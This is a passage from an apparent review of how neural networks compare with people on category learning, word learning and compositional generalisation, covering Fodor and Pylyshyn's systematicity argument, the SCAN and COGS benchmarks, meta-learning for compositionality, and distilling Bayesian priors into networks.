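Most of these studies compare networks with results from older experiments on people, but Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, gave 24 children aged five to seven and a convolutional network the same pictures. For each of six invented categories, the learner saw six pairs of objects, with labels for one, three or all six pairs, and then had to say which of 12 new objects belonged. Shape, size or surface pattern defined each category. In half of the categories the pairs were well matched, which made the defining feature easy to see, and in the other half irrelevant differences obscured it.

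| Defining feature | Pairs | Children, 1 label | Children, 6 labels | Network, 1 label | Network, 6 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | well matched | 100% | 96% | 53% | 80% |
| Shape | poorly matched | 79% | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Pattern | well matched | 100% | 100% | 68% | 90% |
| Pattern | poorly matched | 81% | 82% | 72% | 93% |
| Size | well matched | 69% | 100% | 91% | 90% |
| Size | poorly matched | 56% | 48% | 100% | 100% |

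Shape was easy for the children and size was hard, while the reverse was true for the network. Extra labels made no reliable difference to the children overall. The labels helped the network with pattern, but with shape only when the pairs were well matched.

The comparison is uneven. For pairs without labels, the experimenter told the children only to look, while the network received a signal that the two objects were the same kind or different kinds. The network also went through its pictures 200 times. Despite this extra help, it still did worst on shape. But the children had at least five years of experience seeing and naming things, and Qiu and Leong leave the effect of earlier training on the network to future work. The result is good evidence that this kind of network does not start out with a child's preferences, but it can't show what the same network would do after a child's experience.

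### A new-word test that no learner could pass

Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, studied the same question in language models, without pictures. Cacioli trained small transformers on invented sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", where the three invented adjectives stand for a shape, a colour and a texture. In the main version, each of 32 nouns always appeared with the same shape word, as "blicket" did with "mundi", while the other two words varied. A learner could therefore discover that things with the same name share a shape. The main experiment used 120 networks, of three sizes and trained on eight versions of the sentences. Another 30 networks were trained on only a quarter or half of the sentences.

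For trained nouns, the networks always gave the right shape word a higher probability than a wrong one. For new nouns, they did so about 51 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Cacioli concludes that a network trained to predict the next word learns individual facts about nouns but not the overhypothesis behind them.

The test cannot support this conclusion. It asked which of two shape words went with a noun that had never appeared with any shape, and the right answer was whichever one the experimenter had assigned to it. Someone who knows that every bag of marbles holds a single colour still can't say which colour is in a bag that nobody has opened. The formula for Kemp's model makes the same point. After n examples of a new noun, of which n_k had shape k, the probability that the next has shape k is

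$$P(k) = \frac{n_k + \alpha\beta_k}{n + \alpha}$$

With no examples, α, which represents the overhypothesis, cancels out, and the formula reduces to β_k, the share of that shape among all categories. With ten equally common shapes, each has a probability of 0.1, so an ideal learner would also score 50 per cent. Cacioli estimated that an ideal learner would infer an α of about 0.005 from these sentences. After one example, the formula would then give the shape in that example a probability of over 0.99.

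An impossible test also explains why accuracy stayed close to 50 per cent with larger networks, with more sentences, and even when Cacioli scrambled the sentences so that there was no general rule to find. Any network would be expected to score about 50 per cent on such a test, so these results don't support Cacioli's view that the failure is robust.

Cacioli ran a fairer test. The network first read one sentence about a new noun, "A zull is a sallo lavo glaven thing", and then completed another about a zull. The example improved the correct shape word's average rank from 5.7 to 4.3, but it helped equally when the second sentence was about a different new noun. The networks seem to have picked up the adjective without linking it to "zull". This failure fits another of Cacioli's findings, that the networks relied heavily on the wording of the sentence and little on the noun.

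The new nouns had not appeared in training, so the network had never adjusted the numbers that represent them, and its representations of them were almost identical. A network that can't tell "zull" from another new noun can't learn what a zull is, whatever it has learned about nouns in general. A better test would let the network read the new nouns in sentences that don't mention shape, colour or texture, then give it one example and ask it whether the next zull is more likely to share the example's shape or its colour.

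## Can practice teach a neural network to combine words in new ways?

People can usually understand new combinations of familiar words, as the adults who learned the invented language did. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks cannot explain this ability, and that psychologists should therefore not model the mind as a neural network. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni later tried to answer this argument with meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), a procedure that gives a network practice in many small invented languages.

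### The argument from systematicity

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn observed that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They called this property systematicity, and contrasted it with learning a language from an enormous phrase book. A tourist could memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have gaps like that in how they combine words, although they can have gaps in vocabulary, such as knowing "cat" but not "deciduous conifer".

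Fodor and Pylyshyn believed that thought is like language in this respect, and that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They were also willing to bet that any animal able to learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle could learn to choose a picture of a triangle larger than a square.

Their explanation is that thoughts have components, as sentences do, and that mental processes respond to how those components are arranged. The two thoughts about John and the girl therefore contain the same components in different arrangements. A mental process might, for example, take any thought of the form "P and Q" and produce P, however complicated P and Q are. Fodor and Pylyshyn called a mind that works this way "Classical", because ordinary computers also work by manipulating structured symbols. The symbols make up what Fodor called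 a language of thought.

The networks of the 1980s seemed to lack both. In the simplest kind, one unit stands for "A and B", and activating it activates another unit that stands for A. The label we write on the first unit contains the letter A, but the unit itself has no parts. It is therefore as easy to build a network that infers P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q" as one that makes both inferences. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a designer could always add the missing unit, but objected that nothing about networks requires it. The claim that the mind is a network therefore doesn't by itself explain why every mind is systematic.

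This argument is about whether networks guarantee systematicity, so a single systematic network would not refute it. Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed that a network could implement a Classical mind, much as a computer's circuits run a program. *Systematicity redux* describes the resulting dilemma. If a network theory can't explain systematicity, it fails as a theory of the mind, and if it explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought, it is not an alternative to the language of thought.

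Critics have mostly replied that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed, or that more sophisticated networks are more systematic. Both replies depend on how people and networks behave when they have to combine familiar parts in new ways.

### How standard networks failed

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested networks on SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands built from 13 words. Each command has one correct sequence of actions. "Jump opposite left and walk thrice", for example, means turning left twice, jumping once and walking three times. They used recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time while updating a running summary, and then produce the actions one at a time. They trained many versions and tested them on commands that they had left out of training. The table gives the accuracy of the best version for each test:

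| What the test commands required | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Sequences of 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Combining "turn left" with other words, after training on it alone | 90.3% |
| Combining "jump" with other words, after training on it alone | 1.2% |

One network got about 93 per cent of new commands right after training on only 4 per cent of the full set. But most of the pieces of those new commands had already appeared in training, so the network mainly had to put them together.

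The last test is the closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. In training, the network saw "run", "run twice" and "walk opposite left and run twice". It also saw "jump" thousands of times, but only on its own. It then almost always failed on commands such as "jump twice". It did much better in the same test with "turn left", because commands such as "walk left" also involve turning left, so it had seen that action in many sequences.

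Lake and Baroni compared the summaries that one network computed for different commands. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, "run" and "look" had a similarity of 0.73, but the command closest to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. The network had not grouped jumping with the other actions. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that nothing in its training showed that "jump" was the same sort of word as "run". When they added eight different commands that combined "jump" with other words to the training data, accuracy on the rest rose to 38.3 per cent. With 32 it reached 88.4 per cent, but a learner who had grasped the rule for "twice" would not need so many examples.

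Even the successful networks made unsystematic errors. One that had mostly mastered "turn left" handled "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left". Convolutional networks later did better than recurrent ones on SCAN, but their errors were also unsystematic, according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019). *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that a network can do well on SCAN without generalising in the strong sense that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind.

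*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) tests networks on sentences closer to ordinary English. A network has to translate each sentence into a logical formula that says who did what to whom. It trains on 24,155 examples and is then tested on 21 kinds of sentence that were missing from training but that a speaker of English could understand. For example, the network sees "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence in training, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", and then has to interpret "The baby liked the hedgehog". Transformers and recurrent networks scored 96 to 99 per cent on new sentences of the kinds they had trained on, but only 16 to 35 per cent on the 21 missing kinds.

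Most of the networks' successes came on the 18 kinds of generalisation that put a familiar word into a familiar structure, which Kim and Linzen call lexical generalisation. The other three kinds require a new structure, and accuracy on them was zero or close to it. In one of these, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in the training sentences but as subjects in the test sentences, as in "The cake on the table burned". Fodor and Pylyshyn cite evidence, collected by the psychologist Steven Pinker, that children never go through a stage in which subjects and objects have different internal structures. This is one of the clearest contrasts between children and standard networks.

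In the remaining two structural tests, the networks trained on phrases nested up to two deep and had to interpret phrases nested three to twelve deep. People also find deep nesting difficult, so it would be unfair to fault the networks for failing at twelve levels. But people can understand three to five levels of nesting like that in "Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced", and the transformer got none of these right. A transformer five times larger did no better. Giving the networks 100 examples of each new word instead of one improved only lexical generalisation.

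Two later papers qualify these results in opposite directions. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) argues that lexical generalisation in COGS amounts to learning to fill fixed templates, so success on it is a modest achievement. *ReCOGS* (2023) finds that incidental details of how COGS writes its formulas greatly affect scores, so some of the structural failures may reflect the notation rather than a failure to understand the sentence.

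### Training on invented languages

In their SCAN paper, Lake and Baroni had suggested exposing a network to many learning environments with similar rules, so that it would have to discover what they share. Their 2023 paper does this with MLC. The version for the invented-language task with coloured circles, which they also gave to people, works as follows:

1. A program invents a language. It pairs four words with four colours at random and makes up three function words. Each function takes one or two arguments and arranges copies of them in a random order. The function "lug", for example, might turn "dax lug wif" into the colour of "wif", then "dax", "wif", "dax" and "dax". One further rule, which puts the outputs of neighbouring phrases in the order of the words, is the same in every language.
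2. The program uses the language to write up to 14 study examples with their answers, and ten queries.
3. The network receives each query together with all the study examples, but never sees the rules. It outputs a probability for each possible circle at each position.
4. The program compares these probabilities with the target answer and adjusts the weights slightly to make the target more probable.
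5. The next episode brings a new language. There are 100,000 training episodes, and the network goes through them 50 times.

The score in step 4 is the loss from Gandhi and Lake's word-learning test, averaged over the target answer:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},\,x,\,S)$$

Here x is the query, S is the set of study examples, and y₁ to y_T are the circles in the target answer, followed by a signal to stop. The loss is zero only if the network gives every circle in the target a probability of 1.

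The network is an ordinary transformer with about 1.4 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and no added machinery for handling symbols. Because "dax" means something different in each episode, the weights can't store its meaning, only a way of working out meanings from the study examples and combining them. To make this easier, Lake and Baroni also included each study instruction as an extra query, which the network could answer by finding the matching example and copying its output. They froze the weights after training, so any learning in the test had to happen in context.

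### Why some of the target answers are wrong

Lake and Baroni wanted to model people, who make mistakes on this task, so they trained the network to give the correct answer in 80 per cent of cases and a human-style mistake in the other 20 per cent. A virtual coin toss decided between two kinds of mistake. The first translates each word into one colour, so "dax lug wif" might become RED BLUE GREEN, with an arbitrary colour for "lug". The second follows the language's rules but may swap a function's two arguments. If "dax" is RED and "wif" is GREEN, the correct answer is GREEN RED GREEN RED RED and the swapped one is RED GREEN RED GREEN GREEN.

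A network trained on both correct and incorrect targets minimises its loss by giving each answer a probability that matches how often it occurs. Its most probable answer should then be correct, but answers sampled from its probabilities will include some mistakes. Lake and Baroni trained the network ten times and chose the most systematic run, which showed this pattern. The network's most probable answers to the queries that people had answered were all correct. When they sampled its answers, 82.4 per cent were correct, compared with 80.7 per cent for people.

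Those two figures are close because Lake and Baroni chose the 80 per cent to match human accuracy. Some finer comparisons are more informative. The network was right on 77.8 per cent of queries that needed longer outputs than any study example, about five points more than people. The queries that people found hard also tended to be hard for the network (a correlation of 0.79 across ten queries). The mix of errors matched less well. One-to-one translations made up 56.3 per cent of the network's errors, more than twice their share of people's errors. Iconic concatenation made up 13.8 per cent of the network's errors with "kiki", well below the share for people.

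Lake and Baroni also measured how well each of several models predicted people's answers. They added up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to each answer. The total is negative, and a total closer to zero is better. A difference of eight points means that one model gave the whole set of answers a probability about 3,000 times as high as the other did. On the task with study examples, they counted any smaller difference as a tie.

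| Model | Task with study examples | Guessing without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses circles at random | −1,926.5 | −1,547.0 |
| MLC, practising only on copying | −1,586.4 | −1,341.4 |
| Same transformer without meta-learning | −1,264.7 | not applicable |
| Correct rules, with random slips | −538.8 | not applicable |
| MLC, practising only on correct answers | −496.9 | −1,218.3 |
| Explicit rules, with human biases | −357.2 | −1,008.5 |
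| MLC with human-style targets | −358.1 | −693.1 |
| MLC trained for both tasks | −349.2 | −635.7 |

The copying version trained on the same study examples but never had to answer a new query, and it did badly. The network therefore needed practice at going beyond the examples, not just exposure to many languages.

The version that practised only on correct answers (Lake and Baroni call it "algebraic only") learned to follow the rules, but predicted people's answers far less well than the full version, by about 139 points. The full version learned to make human mistakes from its training targets, not just from practice at combining words. The result supports the idea that a network can take on human biases from its training, but does not explain why people have them.

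On the task with study examples, a program that combined explicit rules with the same biases did as well as MLC, so that comparison gives no reason to prefer a network to a set of rules. MLC was much better at predicting people's guesses when there were no examples, but this comparison is less even, because Lake and Baroni trained MLC directly on the guesses of 23 or 24 people and tested it on the others, while the rule-based program had only the three biases its designers gave it. So people's guesses contain regularities that the three biases leave out, and a network can learn some of them from a couple of dozen people.

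### Back to "jump"

Lake and Baroni also applied MLC to SCAN and COGS, where there are no human answers to imitate. For each episode, they shuffled the meanings of some words instead of inventing a new language. In one SCAN episode, "jump" might mean walking and "left" running, while words such as "twice" and "around" kept their meanings. The network had to work out the shuffled meanings from ten study examples. In the test, the words had their usual meanings, and one study example showed that "jump" means jumping.

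| Test | Errors, ordinary transformer | Errors, MLC |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, combining "jump" with other words | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, new combinations with "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| SCAN, new combinations with "opposite right" | 100.00% | 0.06% |
| COGS, lexical generalisation | 6.08% | 0.87% |

The ordinary transformer has the same architecture, so the difference comes from the training. But because the shuffling keeps exchanging the meanings of "jump" and "run", the network also learns that they are the same sort of word, which is information the earlier networks lacked. Lake and Baroni decided which words to shuffle. For COGS, they grouped 406 common nouns, 103 names and two kinds of verb, and occasionally replaced a common noun with a name. They argue, plausibly, that a learner could discover such groups from the contexts in which words appear, but their procedure takes the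 groups as given.

Shuffling did not help with longer or more complex outputs. MLC got every answer wrong on SCAN's longer action sequences and on the three structural tests in COGS. Lake and Baroni relate these failures to productivity, the ability to handle increasingly long and complex expressions, which Fodor and Pylyshyn had distinguished from systematicity. COGS's notation may explain part of the failure there, but not the failure on SCAN.

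In the invented language, by contrast, the network coped with outputs longer than any in the study examples. The program that generated its practice episodes drew study examples and queries from the same range of lengths, so some practice queries presumably needed longer answers than their study examples did. In SCAN, no practice episode could contain an answer longer than 22 actions. Lake and Baroni conclude that MLC does not make a network good at kinds of generalisation it has never practised. The queries in a new episode can differ systematically from its study examples, but the episode as a whole has to resemble those the network has practised on.

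### Were the test languages new?

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, argue that even the successes are narrower than they look. They examined the 200 validation episodes that Lake and Baroni had set aside to check the network during training. Of these, 179 used a set of three functions that had already occurred together in training, though possibly with different invented words naming them. The network might therefore have memorised common sets of functions and learned to work out which word named which function.

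Lake and Baroni excluded a validation language only if it had the same rules as a training language, in any order, so a language in which "fep" and "lug" had exchanged meanings could count as new. They applied a stricter standard to the language that people learned, removing from training any language that would match it after relabelling the words and colours. The criticism therefore applies to the validation episodes, not to the comparison with people. The functions in the human task could still have occurred individually in training, though Lake and Baroni report that their best network could also infer some functions it had never practised.

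The count also doesn't show that the network relied on memory. Even with familiar functions, it had to work out the new vocabulary from the study examples and apply several functions in the right order. Comparing its accuracy on the 21 episodes with unfamiliar sets and on the 179 others could help show whether it relied on memory, but Woydt and colleagues don't report this comparison.

A combination in a test can look new but be equivalent to one the network saw in training. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers to apply sequences of simple functions to strings of letters. Different sequences can always give the same result. For example, sorting the letters and then picking the most common one is equivalent to doing these steps in reverse order. When the training sequences included an equivalent of each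 test sequence, networks trained only on final answers got 70 per cent of the test right. When Pruthi and colleagues removed the equivalents, the figure fell to 4 per cent. Some earlier reports of success may therefore have come from tests with equivalents in the training data. Networks also trained on the result of every intermediate step did almost perfectly on new sequences of the same length.

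Woydt and colleagues also looked for episodes in which the network failed by rerunning Lake and Baroni's released network on the validation episodes and sampling ten answers to each query. On the three worst episodes, it answered correctly 41, 52 and 54 per cent of the time. In the worst one, "fep" meant repeating something twice and "gazzer" meant repeating it three times, but the network treated both as meaning three times. The only study example that contained "fep" also contained "gazzer", and its answer had six circles, which fits only if the two words differ.

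In another episode, Woydt and colleagues wrote their own queries. The network consistently grouped the words in a way that the language's designers had not intended. A learner could reasonably do that, but the network also got a few queries wrong for which both groupings give the same answer, and those errors are hard to explain by a mistaken rule.

The low scores are partly to be expected. The released network's name matches Lake and Baroni's description of the version trained on human-style mistakes, and sampled answers from that version should be wrong about a fifth of the time. Picking the worst three of 200 episodes also exaggerates the problem. But if the network were right 80 per cent of the time on every episode, chance alone would rarely take any score much below 68 per cent, assuming about 100 sampled answers per episode. A score of 41 per cent therefore points to a real weakness.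 Lake and Baroni also did not include confusing "twice" with "three times" among the mistakes they put into the training.

Woydt and colleagues blame the network's having to answer in a single step, with no chance to state a rule, check it against the study examples and correct it. They see more promise in language models trained to reason through a problem in steps, and Pruthi and colleagues' results for intermediate steps fit that view. For Woydt and colleagues, a successful learner should consistently avoid unsystematic errors.

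### Can behaviour settle the dispute?

People may not meet that standard either. In the invented-language experiment, they got about a fifth of the answers wrong even with all the examples in front of them. Woydt and colleagues suppose that a person would see that "fep" and "gazzer" differ, which seems likely, but they did not test people on their three worst episodes. So those episodes show that the network is unreliable, but not that it is less reliable than a person.

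In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Lake and four colleagues argue that researchers should hold people and networks to the same empirical standard. Fodor and Pylyshyn inferred a language of thought from what people can do. If the same behaviour in a network is not evidence of symbols, it was never strong evidence of symbols in people. Anyone who still believes that the mind works by manipulating symbols must either find other evidence or show that networks succeed by implementing a symbolic system.

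Lake and colleagues also propose a different role for symbols, based on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between levels of explanation. One can explain bird flight by describing the aerodynamics that any flying thing must obey, or by describing feathers and muscles. Similarly, a grammar can describe the problem that a language learner has to solve, while something like a neural network solves it. The rules of an invented language determine which answers are correct, whether or not the learner has anything like those rules in its head.

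This proposal directly contradicts Fodor and Pylyshyn, who insisted that the symbols in a Classical mind correspond to physical structures in the brain, and that these structures cause what a person does. But Lake and colleagues accept that neural networks behave in these human ways only after training on data that symbolic systems produced. A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that such systems, including the language children hear, must have got their structure from human minds, so the proposal still has to explain those minds.

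Behavioural evidence can settle some of this. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked what mechanism could ensure that every mind is systematic, and the only candidate they saw was the Classical one. MLC offers practice as another. Woydt and colleagues agree that a training method that reliably produced systematic networks would contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn's main criticism, though a single systematic network would not. The important measure is therefore how reliably MLC produces systematic networks, and its perfect score on the human task came from the best of ten runs.

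The two accounts also make different predictions. If systematicity comes from practice, a learner should have gaps wherever it has had no practice, as the network did with SCAN's longer sequences. If it comes from the basic design of the mind, the only gaps should be those explained by limits of memory and attention. Researchers could test this by giving people and networks problems unlike any that either has practised, though people's decades of experience make such problems hard to find. Lake and colleagues note that people also fail on some long and deeply nested sentences, and that networks' difficulties with length may sometimes have a similar cause. That explanation seems unlikely for a transformer that fails at three levels of nesting.

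Behaviour alone can't show which mechanism produced it, because a lookup table, a learned approximation and a set of explicit rules can all give the same answers on a limited test. Wider tests make a lookup table less plausible but may not separate the other two. Mechanisms are easier to investigate in networks than in brains, because researchers can change one part of a network's internal activity and see what happens to its answers. They have found small groups of components in transformers that together perform a specific task, such as identifying who received a drink in a sentence about John and Mary. Some of these components reappear in other tasks and languages, as parts of a symbolic system might, but the groups can stop working after a minor change to the sentence.

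If researchers found something like a language of thought inside a network trained with MLC, both sides could see it as support for their view. Fodor and Pylyshyn would say the network merely implements a Classical mind. Lake and Baroni could answer that an ordinary network acquired the symbols through practice, without anyone building them in. Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument is about what kind of system the mind is, which is compatible with a child either being born with such a system or developing it by learning.

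## How else can human-like biases be put into a network?

MLC works by having a network practice the skill that the test measures. Irie and Lake (2024), in *Neural networks that overcome classic challenges through practice*, argue that ordinary training rarely provides this practice, so researchers have underestimated neural networks. They call this the problem of incentive and practice. Training improves whatever lowers the loss, and the usual loss does not depend on how well a network learns a new word from one example.

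A network that learns to classify animals and then learns to classify written characters often loses much of its skill with animals. During the second task, the loss measures only mistakes on characters, so the network isn't penalized for forgetting the animals. Gandhi and Lake's networks failed to learn mutual exclusivity for a similar reason.

The remedy is to build episodes whose loss measures the missing skill. For example, an episode might show animals, then characters, and then test both. Irie and Lake acknowledge that people have to design these episodes, and that a network will probably fail on problems very different from those it was trained on. The methods below differ mainly in where the training problems come from and how much the designer has to know about the bias beforehand.

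### Training the starting point

If a Bayesian model already describes a human bias, researchers can use it to generate a network's training tasks, which is called distilling a prior. A program samples thousands of tasks from the model, so tasks with a higher prior probability appear more often, and the network meta-learns from the samples.

One way to do the last step is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced in 2017. Unlike MLC, MAML changes the network's weights for each new task, and the episodes teach the network which weights to start from. Each episode has four steps:

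1. Copy the network.
2. Train the copy briefly on a few examples of one task.
3. Test the copy on other examples of the same task.
4. Adjust the original network's weights so that a new copy would do better after the same brief training.

With a single training step per task, the starting weights θ that MAML looks for are

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i^{\text{test}}\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_i^{\text{train}}(\theta)\big)$$

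N is the number of tasks, α is the size of the training step, and the expression in the large brackets is the copy's weights after that step.

The earlier insect example shows how a starting point can act like a prior. Suppose a tiny network has one weight, its estimate of a species' average length. If it is trained on many species whose averages cluster around 10 centimetres, the best starting weight is 10. The biologist's three specimens average 14.3 centimetres, and each training step moves the weight part of the way towards that average. A step that covers 87 per cent of the distance takes it to 13.8, the answer Bayes' rule gives. In 2018 Erin Grant and colleagues proved a correspondence of this kind, in which MAML estimates the prior of a hierarchical Bayesian model.

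The match depends on the number of steps and specimens, though. A second step of the same size would take the guess almost to 14.3, leaving the prior with almost no influence. Under Bayes' rule, the guess also moves further when there is more evidence, covering 69 per cent of the distance after one specimen and 92 per cent after five, while a fixed step always covers 87 per cent.

### Logical concepts

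Marinescu and colleagues used MAML to distil the prior of Rational Rules, a Bayesian model that Noah Goodman and colleagues published in 2008. The model assumes that people look for a logical formula that defines a concept, and it gives shorter formulas a higher prior probability. The practice tasks were 10,000 concepts sampled from this prior, each defined over objects with four binary features.

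They then compared the network with people in an older experiment, who had learned that five objects belonged to category A and four to category B, and then sorted all 16 possible objects. A rule that fits all nine examples is complicated, but "A if the first feature is 0" gets seven right. People put the object 0100 in category A 83 per cent of the time, and the network gave this a probability of 84 per cent. For 1111 the figures were 15 and 14 per cent. Over all 16 objects, the network accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in people's answers, and Rational Rules itself for 98 per cent. The same network with random starting weights gave every object a probability of 52 per cent, so it accounted for none of the variation.

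The network did much worse on another old experiment, in which the examples in category A were the ones whose last two features matched. By the end of learning, people put the new object 0000 in category A 66 per cent of the time, but the network gave it only a 14 per cent chance of belonging there. Marinescu and colleagues think this is probably because the rule needs a long formula, so rules like it seldom came up in training. A network that learns its prior from samples will be least reliable about whatever is rare in them.

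They suggest that sampling concepts about shape more often than concepts about other features could add a shape bias. This would probably work, but the designer must already know the bias and be able to write it down as probabilities.

### Formal languages and speech to children

McCoy and Griffiths (2025) applied the same method to language in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. They started with formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. One contains AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. If A stands for a preposition and B for the noun phrase after it, this pattern resembles the way English speakers stack phrases, as in "under the vase on the table in the library".

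Their prior comes from a Bayesian model by Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi. The model builds languages out of a few operations, such as joining strings, choosing between them, repeating one any number of times, and keeping two parts of a string the same. It gives higher probability to languages that need fewer operations. McCoy and Griffiths trained a recurrent network on 25,000 episodes. In each one, the network learned to predict the next symbol in a language sampled from this prior. They also tried transformers, but distillation worked less well.

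They tested the distilled network on 56 formal languages from Yang and Piantadosi, with between one and 10,000 example strings. The score compares the strings to which a learner assigns the highest probability with the most common strings in the real language. The distilled network scored close to the Bayesian learner, while the same network with random starting weights needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian learner. The Bayesian learner took between a minute and seven days to learn one language, and the distilled network took at most five minutes.

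This speed made it possible to try real English, which is too much for the Bayesian learner. McCoy and Griffiths trained the network on 8.6 million words that parents had said to their children. They measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between when it predicts the next one, so lower is better:

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Statistical model that looks at the previous four words | 24.4 |
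| Same network, random starting weights | 19.75 |
| Best earlier network | 19.69 |
| Distilled network | 19.66 |

The distilled network reliably outperforms the same network with random starting weights, but by less than half of one per cent. With this much text, an inductive bias can add little. When McCoy and Griffiths used smaller portions of the text, down to one sixty-fourth, distillation often helped more, though not in a simple pattern. It helped most in small networks with little text and in large networks with a lot, and it never did much harm.

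They also tested grammar with pairs of sentences, one correct and one not, such as "Who will the judge and the spy visit?" and "Who will the judge visit the spy and?". A network was right if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability. Distillation slightly improved scores on all four sets of pairs. In two of the sets, most of the gain came from sentences with stacked phrases, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". Without those sentences, the distilled and ordinary networks scored 73.1 and 73.3 per cent on one set, and 71.8 and 71.3 per cent on the other. So the bias helped mainly with English sentences that resemble the formal languages.

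To check that the network had picked up the intended bias, McCoy and Griffiths left an operation out of the prior and distilled it again. As expected, a network that had practised without repetition was worse at formal languages that need repetition. In the English text, where parents often repeat themselves, 2.8 per cent of sentences are identical to the one before. The distilled network was especially good at predicting a sentence it had just read. The researchers had expected this because the prior included an operation that keeps two parts the same, but a network distilled without that operation did just as well. McCoy and Griffiths conclude that distillation reliably transfers a bias to the kind of problem the network practised on, and that its effects elsewhere are harder to predict.

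### Did the network really acquire a prior?

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, offer another explanation for these results. If meta-learning transfers a preference for simple languages, practising mostly on complicated ones should make a network worse. They created 5,000 formal languages and gave some networks mostly simple ones and others mostly complicated ones, but this made no real difference. Some networks that had practised on a single language did at least as well. In one such language, every string is some number of a's followed by equal numbers of b's and then c's.

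Their explanation is that this language forces a network to count, which helps it learn other languages. A closely related kind of recurrent network, which earlier work had found unable to count in this way, gained nothing from the same practice. The argument is plausible, though Goodale and colleagues didn't look inside the networks for a counter. The single-language episodes also tested each copy on longer strings than it had trained on, which strongly favours counting. McCoy and Griffiths' experiment with missing operations fits both explanations, because a network that never practises repetition would lack both the mechanism for it and the preference for it.

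Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, object that a network's starting weights are not a prior, because they only determine where learning begins, whereas a prior keeps influencing the learner as evidence comes in. They also point out that Grant's proof holds for simple linear models under specific assumptions, which McCoy and Griffiths' network does not meet.

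McCoy and Griffiths trained on each small set of strings for only six to 15 passes. When Well and colleagues continued to 55 passes, the network's predictions for new strings often got worse, especially in languages with a great variety of strings. This is the second step in the insect example, where the data overwhelm the starting point. A true Bayesian learner avoids this problem because going over the same evidence again doesn't make it count for more.

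They also tested the language in which some number of a's precedes the same number of b's. After 1,000 examples with at most 16 a's, the network had a perfect score on the 25 most common strings. It ended strings correctly for up to 38 a's, far past its examples, but ended longer ones too early. Yang and Piantadosi's learner had found the rule, which works at any length. In this language each string has a two-in-three chance of growing by another pair, so strings with more than 38 a's come up only about once in five million. The network therefore approximates the Bayesian learner well on strings it is likely to meet, though it has not learned the exact rule.

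Other methods may avoid some of these problems. In *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, Rochussen and Fortuin (2026) describe a way to learn a full prior over a network's weights from a collection of data sets, which is closer to what Well and colleagues mean by a prior. Another option is to distil the prior into a network that learns in context, so that nobody has to decide how long to train it on each new task.

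### Copying a Bayesian model and then correcting it

In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) trained a transformer on 100,000 episodes sampled from Tenenbaum's Bayesian model of the number game. On sets of numbers that people had seen in an experiment, the transformer's predictions had a correlation of 0.997 with the Bayesian model's, so it behaves almost exactly like a learner with that model's prior, whatever it computes internally.

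Copying the Bayesian model is only as useful as the model itself, and on this larger experiment the model's correlation with people's answers was only 0.66. So Lake and colleagues continued training the network on people's answers to 178 sets of numbers. On 51 other sets, its correlation with people's answers rose to 0.81. A network trained on people's answers without first copying the Bayesian model reached 0.54.

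Comparing the network before and after the second stage shows how the Bayesian model differs from people. Given 66 and 78, the Bayesian model's most probable hypothesis is multiples of 6, with a probability of 0.53, while even numbers get 0.05. People mostly overlook multiples of 6. After training on their answers, the network behaved as if it gave even numbers a probability of 0.46.

Lake and colleagues did the same with the invented language of coloured circles, using the answers of 166 people to eight other sets of rules. Lake and Baroni had written human-style mistakes into MLC's training by hand, but here the network had to pick them up from the answers:

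| | One-to-one errors, share of all errors | Order-keeping errors, share of errors with "kiki" |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24.4% | 23.3% |
| Network after copying the Bayesian model | 10.4% | 0% |
| Network after training on people's answers | 44.4% | 7.0% |

The network acquired both biases, but one too strongly and the other too weakly. It predicted people's answers about as well as the version with handwritten mistakes. The designer no longer needs to know exactly what the bias is, but does need a reasonable first model and enough answers from people. Lake and colleagues stress that the two stages are a way to build models, not an account of how children develop.

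### Learning from people's descriptions

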